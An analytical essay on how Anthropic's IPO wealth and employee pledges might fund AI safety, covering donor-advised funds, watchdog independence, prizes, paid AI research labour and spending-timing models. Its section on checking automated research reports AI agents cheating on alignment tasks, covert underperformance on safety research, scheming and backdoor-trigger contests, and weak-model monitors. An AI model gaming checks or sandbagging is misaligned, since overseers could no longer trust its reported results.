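Nobody has published a breakdown of the pledges by cause, but the public statements are mostly about causes other than reducing AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told the Associated Press in May that she expected more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The only example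 Anthropic has given of how its fund would be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the company plans to keep its AI safety research in-house.

The employees' money looks more promising for AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. But these donors also care about malaria and animal welfare. The total in The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* covers the whole movement, not only AI safety.

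Even a small fraction of the pledged money would add substantially to funding for AI risk. At the offer price, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $66 billion. If 5% went to AI risk, spread evenly over five years, the field would gain about $660 million a year. If 20% did, it would gain $2.6 billion a year, more than all the grants the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected for 2026. These percentages are only illustrations, but they suggest that the choices of a few hundred employees could affect the field more than anything the much larger fund is likely to do.

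### What the match does to political giving

Many employees will use donor-advised funds (DAFs), which Anthropic makes easy by partnering with providers such as Daffy. DAFs have no payout deadline, so the money could sit in them for years.

Advisers can shorten that wait. Coefficient Giving accepts outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help. A busy engineer who lets one of them choose the grants could fund good work within weeks. But if most engineers do so, a few advisers will direct most of the new money, and the field will gain fewer independent judges than donors.

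Money in donor-advised funds can pay for policy research, but charity law bars its use for election campaigns and large lobbying efforts. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. Supporters of AI regulation therefore have to find donors who will pay for this work from taxed income.

The match makes it very expensive to fund political work with the shares instead of giving them to charity. An engineer who gives $10 million in shares to charity with a 3-for-1 match directs $40 million in total. If the engineer sells the same shares to fund political work and pays a third in tax, only $6.7 million is left. The political work would have to do six times as much good per dollar to be the better use of the shares. Some donors believe it does, since a single law can bind every AI company, but few will be confident enough to forgo $33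 million in charitable funding.

The amounts given so far are small. In March 2026 Transformer counted $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI safety measures. One AI safety researcher gave $129,000 to such causes in 2025, more than his income that year. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them. That is about a hundred times the employees' total, but it makes the campaign for regulation dependent on a company that would be regulated. American law also limits what one person may give directly to a federal candidate, so a campaign needs many donors, even if some are very rich.

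### Borrowing and swapping

A group that has been promised shares can sometimes start work before it receives them, most simply by taking out a loan. Suppose a research group wants to hire in January 2027, but its donor can't give it $1 million until June. A foundation with spare cash could lend the group the money. At 8% a year, five months' interest would cost about $33,000, which is a low price for five extra months of work.

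If the gift never arrives, the group is left with a debt. The foundation can take on that risk by making a grant that the group repays only if the gift arrives. Having the employee borrow instead is harder. Lock-up agreements commonly stop insiders from using locked shares as security, and a DAF can't repay its donor's personal loan, because that would use charitable money to benefit the donor. The employee would have to repay the loan from other savings.

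Two donors can also swap causes temporarily. Suppose a donor with cash plans to give $1 million to a malaria charity in January and $1 million to AI safety in June. If the malaria charity can wait, the donor can give the January money to AI safety instead, and the engineer can cover the malaria grant in June. AI safety then gets $1 million five months early, and the malaria charity gets its full grant five months late. The cash donor still has the second $1 million for AI safety in June, so the engineer's own gift to AI safety is no longer needed then.

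Swaps depend on trust, because the engineer can only recommend grants from a DAF and nobody can guarantee the June payment. A fall in the share price might also leave too little to cover it. Swaps work best between people who know each other, or inside a funder that supports both causes.

Coefficient Giving has already acted on expected gifts without any formal swap. When it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion in July 2026, it cited expectations of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", as KSL reports. It could afford to spend more of its own money early because it expected others to fund the work later. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, similarly argued in December 2025 that small donors' money was worth more before the Anthropic money came.

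In February 2026, before the public offering, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell. The offering later valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so employees who kept their shares gained a great deal, but charities went without any money those employees might have donated in the spring.

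### Watchdogs that can't take the money

Much of the most useful AI safety work is checking what companies like Anthropic do. Anthropic's safety policy, which it updated in February 2026, recommends that independent bodies review developers' claims and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, noted soon afterwards that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do these reviews. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei and co-founded Open Philanthropy.

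The groups that might receive such gifts have very different rules about whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, from their executives, and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism takes no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and, for now, none from their employees. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. As of March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so Transformer has its own conflicts of interest when it reports on this subject.

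Critics also fear that donors will unintentionally favour their employer's approach. Someone who has spent years at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company can build advanced AI safely, and will find testing and alignment research more convincing than a campaign to stop development. Transformer expects little of the money to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or MIRI, which has long argued that building superintelligence would be disastrous. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but a spokesperson says he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

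The donation scheme ties giving to power inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that employees get votes on certain matters through a special class of share, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board. The people choosing which watchdogs to support may therefore be among those who need outside scrutiny.

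Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, accepts that paying people to hold you accountable is risky. Yet he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it far better than they understand poverty in distant countries. These two points are compatible because they matter most for different grants. Employees' knowledge is most valuable when they choose which technical research to fund, where other researchers can check the results. Their conflict of interest does the most harm when they choose whom to fund to inspect or oppose their employer.

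Donors with no stake in AI companies could therefore leave the funding of ordinary research to Anthropic's staff and concentrate on evaluators, journalists and campaigners. If they did so as part of a swap arranged with Anthropic employees, a watchdog might reasonably treat their donations as Anthropic money. The outside donors would have to make the choice on their own, and there may not be enough of them. METR's rules protect its judgement, but they also mean that it could be short of money in 2027 while groups around it have more than they can use.

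## Prizes, purchase commitments and paying for AI labour

Most ways of spending the Anthropic money require grantmakers to award it and trained researchers to use it, and both are scarce. Paying for finished results may require fewer grantmakers, and paying for AI systems to do research may require fewer trained researchers. Both approaches can move a lot of money with few staff, but the results can still take years.

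### Paying for results instead of plans

Pull funding is money that a donor promises to whoever delivers a result. A prize rewards the first or best team to reach a goal. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price once someone can supply it. Ordinary grants are "push" funding, because the money comes before the work.

In 2026 some people who expected a flood of new money began to argue that AI safety needs much more pull funding. Ordinary grantmaking usually needs more staff as it grows, but a $100 million prize doesn't need ten times the staff of a $10 million one. A prize may also attract capable people grantmakers haven't heard of. Proposals include an AI safety prize of at least $100 million and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific jobs, such as reproducing the central result of another group's paper.

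Unlike a grant recipient, a prize winner has to do the work before being paid, using savings or someone else's money. That could suit a donor whose shares are still locked up. For example, an Anthropic employee could announce a prize in December 2026 and pay the winner after the lock-up ends. But OscarD (2026) points out in *AI safety prizes* that many people are too poor or too cautious to work for a reward they may never get. OscarD suggests combining prizes with some money up front, and running them through a body that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The collapse of FTX gives entrants good reason to insist on such a body.

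### How long the famous prizes took

In 1996 the Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it more than eight years later, in October 2004. By then 26 teams from seven countries had spent over $100 million, and the prize covered less than a tenth of that. Supporters of prizes count this as tenfold leverage, but teams had to raise the rest from backers such as Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who financed SpaceShipOne.

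DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, got a result much sooner. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 142-mile desert course, and every entrant failed. The next day DARPA announced a second race with double the prize. Five vehicles finished that race 19 months later, in October 2005, and Stanford University's entry won. Many teams had a head start from building vehicles for the first race. Leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later founded Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate company, Waymo, more than a decade after the race.

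A prize can expire unclaimed. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered up to $30 million to private teams that could land a craft on the Moon and explore its surface. It expired in 2018 without a winner, after the teams had invested more than $420 million. The sponsor kept the prize money, but if a prize for safety work failed in the same way, a donor who wanted the work done by 2028 would have lost the time.

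All three prizes had a goal that anyone could check, such as whether a vehicle crossed the finishing line, so the judges needed little time and losers had little to dispute.

### A vaccine commitment that took almost four years

A purchase commitment should work faster when the product already exists, as it did in the best-known example. In February 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Participating manufacturers would get $7 a dose for about the first fifth of the doses in each contract and at most $3.50 for the rest, or about $4.20 on average.

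The scheme began operating in June 2009, 28 months after the pledge, according to a timeline from Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran it. Experts took until December 2007 to settle what an eligible vaccine had to do, and economists worked on the price until April 2008. The first two manufacturers signed up in March 2010. Gavi's *Advance market commitments promising solutions to global health challenges* names Nicaragua as the first country to introduce the vaccine with the scheme's funding, in December 2010, 46 months after the pledge. HuffPost describes a vaccination in Rwanda in April 2009, but the scheme can't have paid for that dose because it wasn't yet operating.

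*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the scheme did little to speed up research on pneumococcal vaccines. One had been on sale since 2000, and other manufacturers were already developing their own. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. They expanded production only enough to fill their contracts, which were based on forecasts that proved too low. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

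MSF wants cheaper vaccines, so it is not neutral, but it draws on two evaluations that the scheme's own secretariat commissioned, and it accepts that the scheme increased supply. Gavi's chief executive said such a vaccine would once have taken a decade to reach poor countries. The commitment may well have brought an existing product to children years earlier without helping anyone invent a better one.

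Much of what AI safety donors might want to buy does not exist yet. In 2006 the committee that recommended pneumococcal disease for the scheme also suggested exploring a second commitment, for a malaria vaccine, to encourage early research. A malaria commitment would have been a closer test of what a commitment could do for AI safety. A single philanthropist could avoid the negotiations between six donors, but would still have to specify the product and wait for someone to develop it.

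### Small prizes use a lot of judges' time

AI safety prizes have been small so far. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a competition called SafeBench for new ways to measure AI risks. According to CAIS's *$250K in Prizes*, entrants had 11 months, from March 2024 to February 2025, and results were due two months later. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition received nearly 100 entries and split $250,000 among eight winners. It therefore took about 13 months from opening to awards, as long as MATS takes to turn an applicant into an independent researcher.

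In 2025 OpenAI launched a $500,000 challenge to find signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. Durner, who entered what appears to be the same contest, counts more than 600 submissions and says 15 teams later presented their work. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model that had been tampered with. Good Ventures lists $20,000 for the winners of an AI safety category at a hackathon. Together these three contests offered $570,000, less than a quarter of 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026.

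Contests of this size may not save any labour. If each of the 600 submissions took a judge one hour, the contest used about a third of a working year of judging to move $500,000. By Coefficient Giving's lowest estimate, a grantmaker would move over $3 million in the same time. A prize saves labour only if it is large or a computer can do most of the judging.

Organisers also have to find entrants. One commenter on OscarD's essay thinks that people who like prizes underestimate this work, which includes approaching possible entrants and giving them quick feedback. The commenter also thinks the size of the prize matters less than people expect, and says that Astral Codex Ten's book review contest has been very good at finding talented writers while some much richer Open Philanthropy contests disappointed. An early AI safety contest, described in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*,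 supports the point. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano planned to give away only $5,000, but they received more than 40 entries in two months and liked them enough to triple the prize money.

### Which safety problems suit a prize

OscarD thinks the best candidate is technology for verifying how companies use their computing power. One idea is a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify what the device must do and how much it may cost. A donor could then promise a prize for a working prototype or agree to buy a set number of the devices.

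Work on controlling models that might be untrustworthy is also fairly easy to score. Contest entrants could be asked to use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model misbehaving, with a fixed amount of computing power. Policy research is a poor fit for contests, because judging whether a policy idea is good can be harder than thinking of it.

Alignment itself is the hardest case for a prize. OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a varied panel of researchers agreed that someone had solved alignment. But progress will probably come in many small steps, and competitors would have a reason to hide partial results from one another. A prize with badly written rules could be worse than none, because people would work to satisfy the rules instead of solving the problem.

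Prizes might also reduce the conflict of interest when AI company employees give money. If employees fund a prize but independent judges award it using published criteria, the donors can't reward their friends or punish their critics. This helps with engineering problems that have clear criteria, but much less with a group like METR, which needs a steady income to keep examining companies regardless of what it finds.

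### Research at $22 an hour

Buying AI labour can be much quicker than any of this. A group with researchers and a working experiment can start more AI agents the same day it receives the money, without hiring anyone.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives an idea of the price. The experiment concerned a problem that humans may face with very capable AI: how to train a strong model using a weaker teacher. Researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

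(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, or about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

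That works out at $400 per agent per day. At that rate, a group would need to run about 900 agents to spend $10 million in four weeks. The experiment used small models, so a group studying larger ones could spend the same amount with fewer agents.

However, adding agents doesn't produce proportionally more ideas. When Anthropic didn't give the nine agents different starting points, they soon settled on similar approaches and made much less progress. The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

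A follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, had better results on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, from before most of its alignment training. The best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Agents also beat human researchers at reducing deception in a small model, closing 85% of the gap on average against the humans' 20%. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run.

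These experiments are good evidence that AI can already do some useful alignment research cheaply. Anthropic sells this labour, so it has an interest in the result, although it has published its code for others to test. The tests measure only known kinds of failure, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

### Who has proposed or paid for AI labour

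*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, proposes that funders openly offer grants for AI labour that grow as a project proves itself. Funder and recipient would agree in advance what evidence would justify the next grant, such as a graph on which some measure of safety keeps rising as spending rises. The essay gives this example, in millions of dollars:

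| Stage | Running the research system | Staff and other costs | Total | Condition for the next grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, one year | 3 | 2 | 5 | Results improve with spending |
| Expansion | 10 | 4 | 14 | Returns have diminished little or not at all |
| Full scale | 100 | 8 | 108 | – |

Staff and other costs fall from 40% of the first grant to 7% of the last. The final stage could start within a few months of the second, but the trial alone may take a year. A group could therefore spend $100 million quickly, but only after a slower search for something worth spending it on. The proposal suits Apollo, which is building a monitoring product and expects this kind of research to benefit from scale. The idea may still be right, but a funder should ask someone other than Apollo to judge the graph.

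Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the nearest thing to such a grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to early July, about a month after the group's founding. The money will pay for researchers, AI agents and the computing power to run experiments. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs.

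In its launch plan, Resolution says most of its expected impact depends on automation working very well, which would take a great deal of AI labour. It still wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If each person cost $500,000 a year, 80 staff would cost $40 million a year, so human labour could remain a large part of the budget. Resolution also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting them from other groups.

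Other funders are buying computing on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can add cloud computing and credits for using AI models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the same programme. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, so a researcher with an existing grant may be able to get more computing without starting a new organisation.

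### Checking the work

Anthropic had to check its agents' work for cheating in both experiments. In the first, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student model choose that answer instead of learning from its teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. In the second, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

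Cheating is easiest to spot when a task has a clear right answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a much more capable model. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Releasing a dangerous model to find these mistakes would be unsafe.

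More research doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The model will pass all three only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but it could pass them all 10% of the time if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Copies of one AI model share their training and are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand experiments by them may provide much less assurance than a thousand independent ones. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote the paper, and Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

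AI labour may deliver less safety research than it appears to. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* is evidence of this, and Mowshowitz discusses the report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Independent groups may also be unable to buy the best labour. Resolution expects AI companies to keep some of their strongest models from general release for long periods. The companies may share these models only with groups that have invested heavily in security, and governments may sometimes stop them from sharing at all. Price could become a problem too. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, links in his newsletter to an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become at least ten times as expensive in the coming years. At $220 an hour, 2,000 hours of an agent's work would cost $440,000, about as much as a well-paid human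 researcher, though more efficient models could offset some of the increase.

A commenter in *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* would give very little extra philanthropic money to experiments that mainly need computing, because AI companies already run many of them and the commenter doubts that experiments can prepare anyone for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Duplication is a strong objection to funding work like Anthropic's, which helps a company train its own product, but a weaker one to funding monitoring and auditing, where outsiders can test claims that a company has reasons not to examine too closely.

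The quickest good use of this money is probably to expand the computing budgets of groups that already have experienced researchers, access to suitable models and a task whose results can be scored reliably. A donor could do that within weeks. For alignment research that needs more judgement, the donor would also have to pay people to check the results, and finding those people takes much longer.

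## Whether short timelines mean spending faster

A donor who could pay for AI labour within weeks still has to decide whether to do so now or invest the money and spend it later. Several people have modelled this choice mathematically, and they agree that a donor who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner should spend faster. But for donors with fairly short timelines, the best spending rates in these models range from 5% to 35% of the money a year.

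### What a delay costs

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at every moment, however long people have already waited. If the median wait is *m* years, the probability that work begins in time after a delay of *L* years is

exp(−λ*L*), where λ = ln 2 ÷ *m*.

The table compares work that starts after six months with work that starts after 18.

| Median wait for AGI | In time after 6 months | In time after 18 months | Improvement needed to justify the extra year |
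|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.71 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 3 years | 0.89 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 10 years | 0.97 | 0.90 | 7% |

The last column shows how much better the later work must be to make up for the risk of starting too late. With a three-year median, a grantmaker who takes an extra year has to find projects that are 26% better. That may be achievable if the year is spent looking for better projects rather than on paperwork, since good grants can be worth several times as much as mediocre ones.

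If money has no use after AGI arrives, a donor who invests the money for a year would need to earn these same percentages to break even. With a median timeline of one year, the investment would have to double.

The formula only covers whether work starts in time, not whether it finishes. It also assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive at every moment, which few forecasters believe. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in exactly a year would give work that starts after six months a 100% chance of starting in time, and work that starts after 18 months no chance.

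### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedule

The most detailed model comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. At each moment the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. With their default values, the three stocks change as follows:

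- Money: d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*, where *r* is the rate of return, *x* is spending on research and *y* is spending on influence.
- Research: d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*. Old research slowly loses its relevance.
- Influence: d*I*/d*t* = *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25*I*. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and *c* falls over time as more groups compete for it.

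The funder wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives on that date by the probability of success given the research and influence built up by then. It adds up the results, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes.

The exponents below 1 represent diminishing returns. Doubling research spending produces only 23% more research. By the same rule, $100 million spent in one year buys about 4 units of research, while $10 million a year for ten years buys about 20. A funder who saves everything for a final rush therefore gets much less research.

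These are the best average annual rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Cook and Corlouer's figures for two of the hard cases vary slightly from place to place.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders were spending an estimated 3% a year at most. The best spending schedule improved the funder's score by 12% to 39% over a steady 4% a year if the median timeline was 2030, but by only 2% to 12% if it was 2050.

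Greater difficulty in reducing AI risk speeds up spending when AGI is near and slows it down when AGI is far off. This is because the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, where early progress raises it only a little and later progress raises it a lot. A funder with decades to wait can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with only a few years has to try for it now.

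The 35% figure depends on guesses about some 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. He later drew most of the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for a spending rate that did well across all the draws. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples, but these rates are a safer guide than the 35%, and they were still well above what funders were spending.

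Another weakness of Cook and Corlouer's main model is that money the funder doesn't spend always grows. They based their estimate of the available money on about $32 billion of wealth, $17 billion of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt 18 days after they published. A donor whose fortune is in one company's shares has an extra reason to spend early, or at least to sell.

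### A warning shortly before AGI

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is a known, short time away and spends part of its remaining money. The headline results don't include this. With a six-month warning, in which the funder can spend 10% of its money, the funder's score rises by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%.

Cook and Corlouer don't expect money spent after the alarm to buy much research, because by then perhaps only a few people inside the leading AI company would have the access needed to do it. They therefore cut the exponent for research from 0.3 to 0.05 after the alarm.

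This change creates an error, which a reviewer pointed out. If $100 million is entered in the model as 100, the money buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it. If it is entered as 100,000,000, the money buys 100 times as much. The choice of units should make no difference, so the 36% and 56% deserve little weight. It is also unclear whether an alarm should speed up earlier spending. It did in the main model, which surprised Cook and Corlouer, but Cook expected the opposite in his later version.

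### Whether leftover money has any value

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, arrives at much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend. Humanity survives if total research spending passes an unknown threshold before AGI arrives, and otherwise goes extinct. The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for both the research needed and the arrival date.

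If the median timeline is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years.

Dickens's funder also wants money left over after AGI, and values it by its logarithm. Suppose the funder has $1,000 million and could spend half of it to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the chance of survival by the logarithm of the money left, in millions, gives 0.50 × ln(1,000) = 3.45 for keeping everything and 0.55 × ln(500) = 3.42 for spending half. The funder therefore keeps the money and accepts a higher risk of extinction, though it would spend half if only survival counted.

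In this example, counting in dollars instead of millions reverses the answer, with scores of 10.4 for keeping the money and 11.0 for spending half. The choice of units amounts to a judgement about how much better it is to survive with little money than to go extinct, and the formula doesn't determine what that judgement should be.

In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value. It was then best to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions to spend all of it at a certain point. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value, so this assumption probably explains much of the gap between the two models. Dickens also assumes that money can turn into research instantly and at any scale, so his funder can wait and then spend heavily without the penalty that Cook and Corlouer impose.

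Dickens added the value of leftover money to show that short timelines speed up spending even when the money has other uses. He didn't claim that including it was more realistic. One reader objected that the size of a charity's bank balance hardly matters next to human survival. The objection seems right for money a donor has already set aside for AI risk, but Coefficient Giving has more reason to value leftover money because it also pays for work on malaria and farm animals.

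Even that reason may be weak if AGI makes the world rich. In Asterisk's July 2026 discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued that fewer causes may need charity in a world of abundance, which strengthens the case for giving now. He also noted that the wealthy have historically given only about 1–1.5% a year. In the same discussion, Berger called a rate of around 10% for the new AI donors "not a crazy assumption".

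### What a better forecast is worth

The best spending rate depends on timelines, so a funder might want to wait for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. According to Cook's summary, a funder that went from being nearly certain of 2039 to being nearly certain of 2027 would gain about 40% by changing its spending schedule. A funder that changed its mind the other way would gain about 20%.

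His more detailed analysis finds that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. This contradicts the summary, so it is unclear which mistake is worse. The results for small changes in confidence are more consistent. A funder that goes from 40% to 60% confidence in short timelines should hardly change its spending, so it has little reason to hold back money while forecasters argue over a year or two.

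None of these models uses a median as close as those some forecasters now give. The 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer used it, and Dickens's "very short" timeline is a decade. In both models, a closer median raises the best spending rate. A median two years away might raise it well above 35%, if there were enough good projects to fund.

### Which timelines a donor should plan for

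A donor who thinks AGI will probably arrive in 2027 might still do more good by preparing for 2035. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", meaning how much good someone could do if it happened. The paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

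People who focus on automation coming in 2027 often argue that fewer others are preparing for it and that the danger of AI taking over is greater. Forethought accepts both points but adds that longer timelines give donors more time to build up money, researchers and understanding. It also argues that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. One of its two authors values that future 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54% more, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both put the value lower for 2045 than for 2035, because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

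On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The authors call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably focus on short timelines. Funders should plan for timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028. That reason applies to the largest fortunes, but someone with $10 million can still find a use for it in 2027.

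Donors also need to consider how likely each timeline is, as well as how much leverage their money would have in it. A donor who thinks a 2027 timeline is three times as likely as a 2035 one should plan for 2035 only if money would do more than three times as much good in that case. Planning for 2035 can still require spending long before then, because a new organisation may need years to become good and a candidate for a junior office needs years to reach a senior one.

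### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a stronger case for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline, and that most philanthropic money should go out during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems would take over AI research and improve very quickly.

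They think investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that the stock market has not priced this in. Once AI can fully replace human workers, charities would no longer have to spend months hiring. Donors would also know more about which problems were urgent, and could find bargains while governments and other large institutions were still adapting. The money might pay for AIs to research defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, or to study how AI models work.

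A tenfold return in three years would easily beat the 26% a year needed to break even with a three-year median. But returns would probably be highest if AI advanced unusually fast, and donors would then have the least time to use them. A donor who saves for years may also come to care about other things. MacAskill and Davidson suggest guarding against this by giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation.

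In a draft that Forethought shared with several people, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Manifund, 2026) that the figure should be 30–50%. She points out that most of 2029's donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast.

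Her example is a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all funding this year. If the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year she expects from other donors will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. Even with Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion a year, the donor's share would be under 3%.

This comparison assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, which would be true if each doubling of total funding did the same amount of good. The assumption would be wrong if the intelligence explosion created huge new opportunities that the other donors ignored.

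Carol N also worries that by the time an AI could run a foundation well, people may have lost most of their influence. Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argues that late money will do little, because people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding.

Carol N thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they have different goals. MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so he puts more weight on steering towards the best ones. Someone with that goal may find good uses for money during the explosion, but someone who mainly wants to stop AI from taking over needs much of the work to be finished before the explosion begins.

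### What early money can buy

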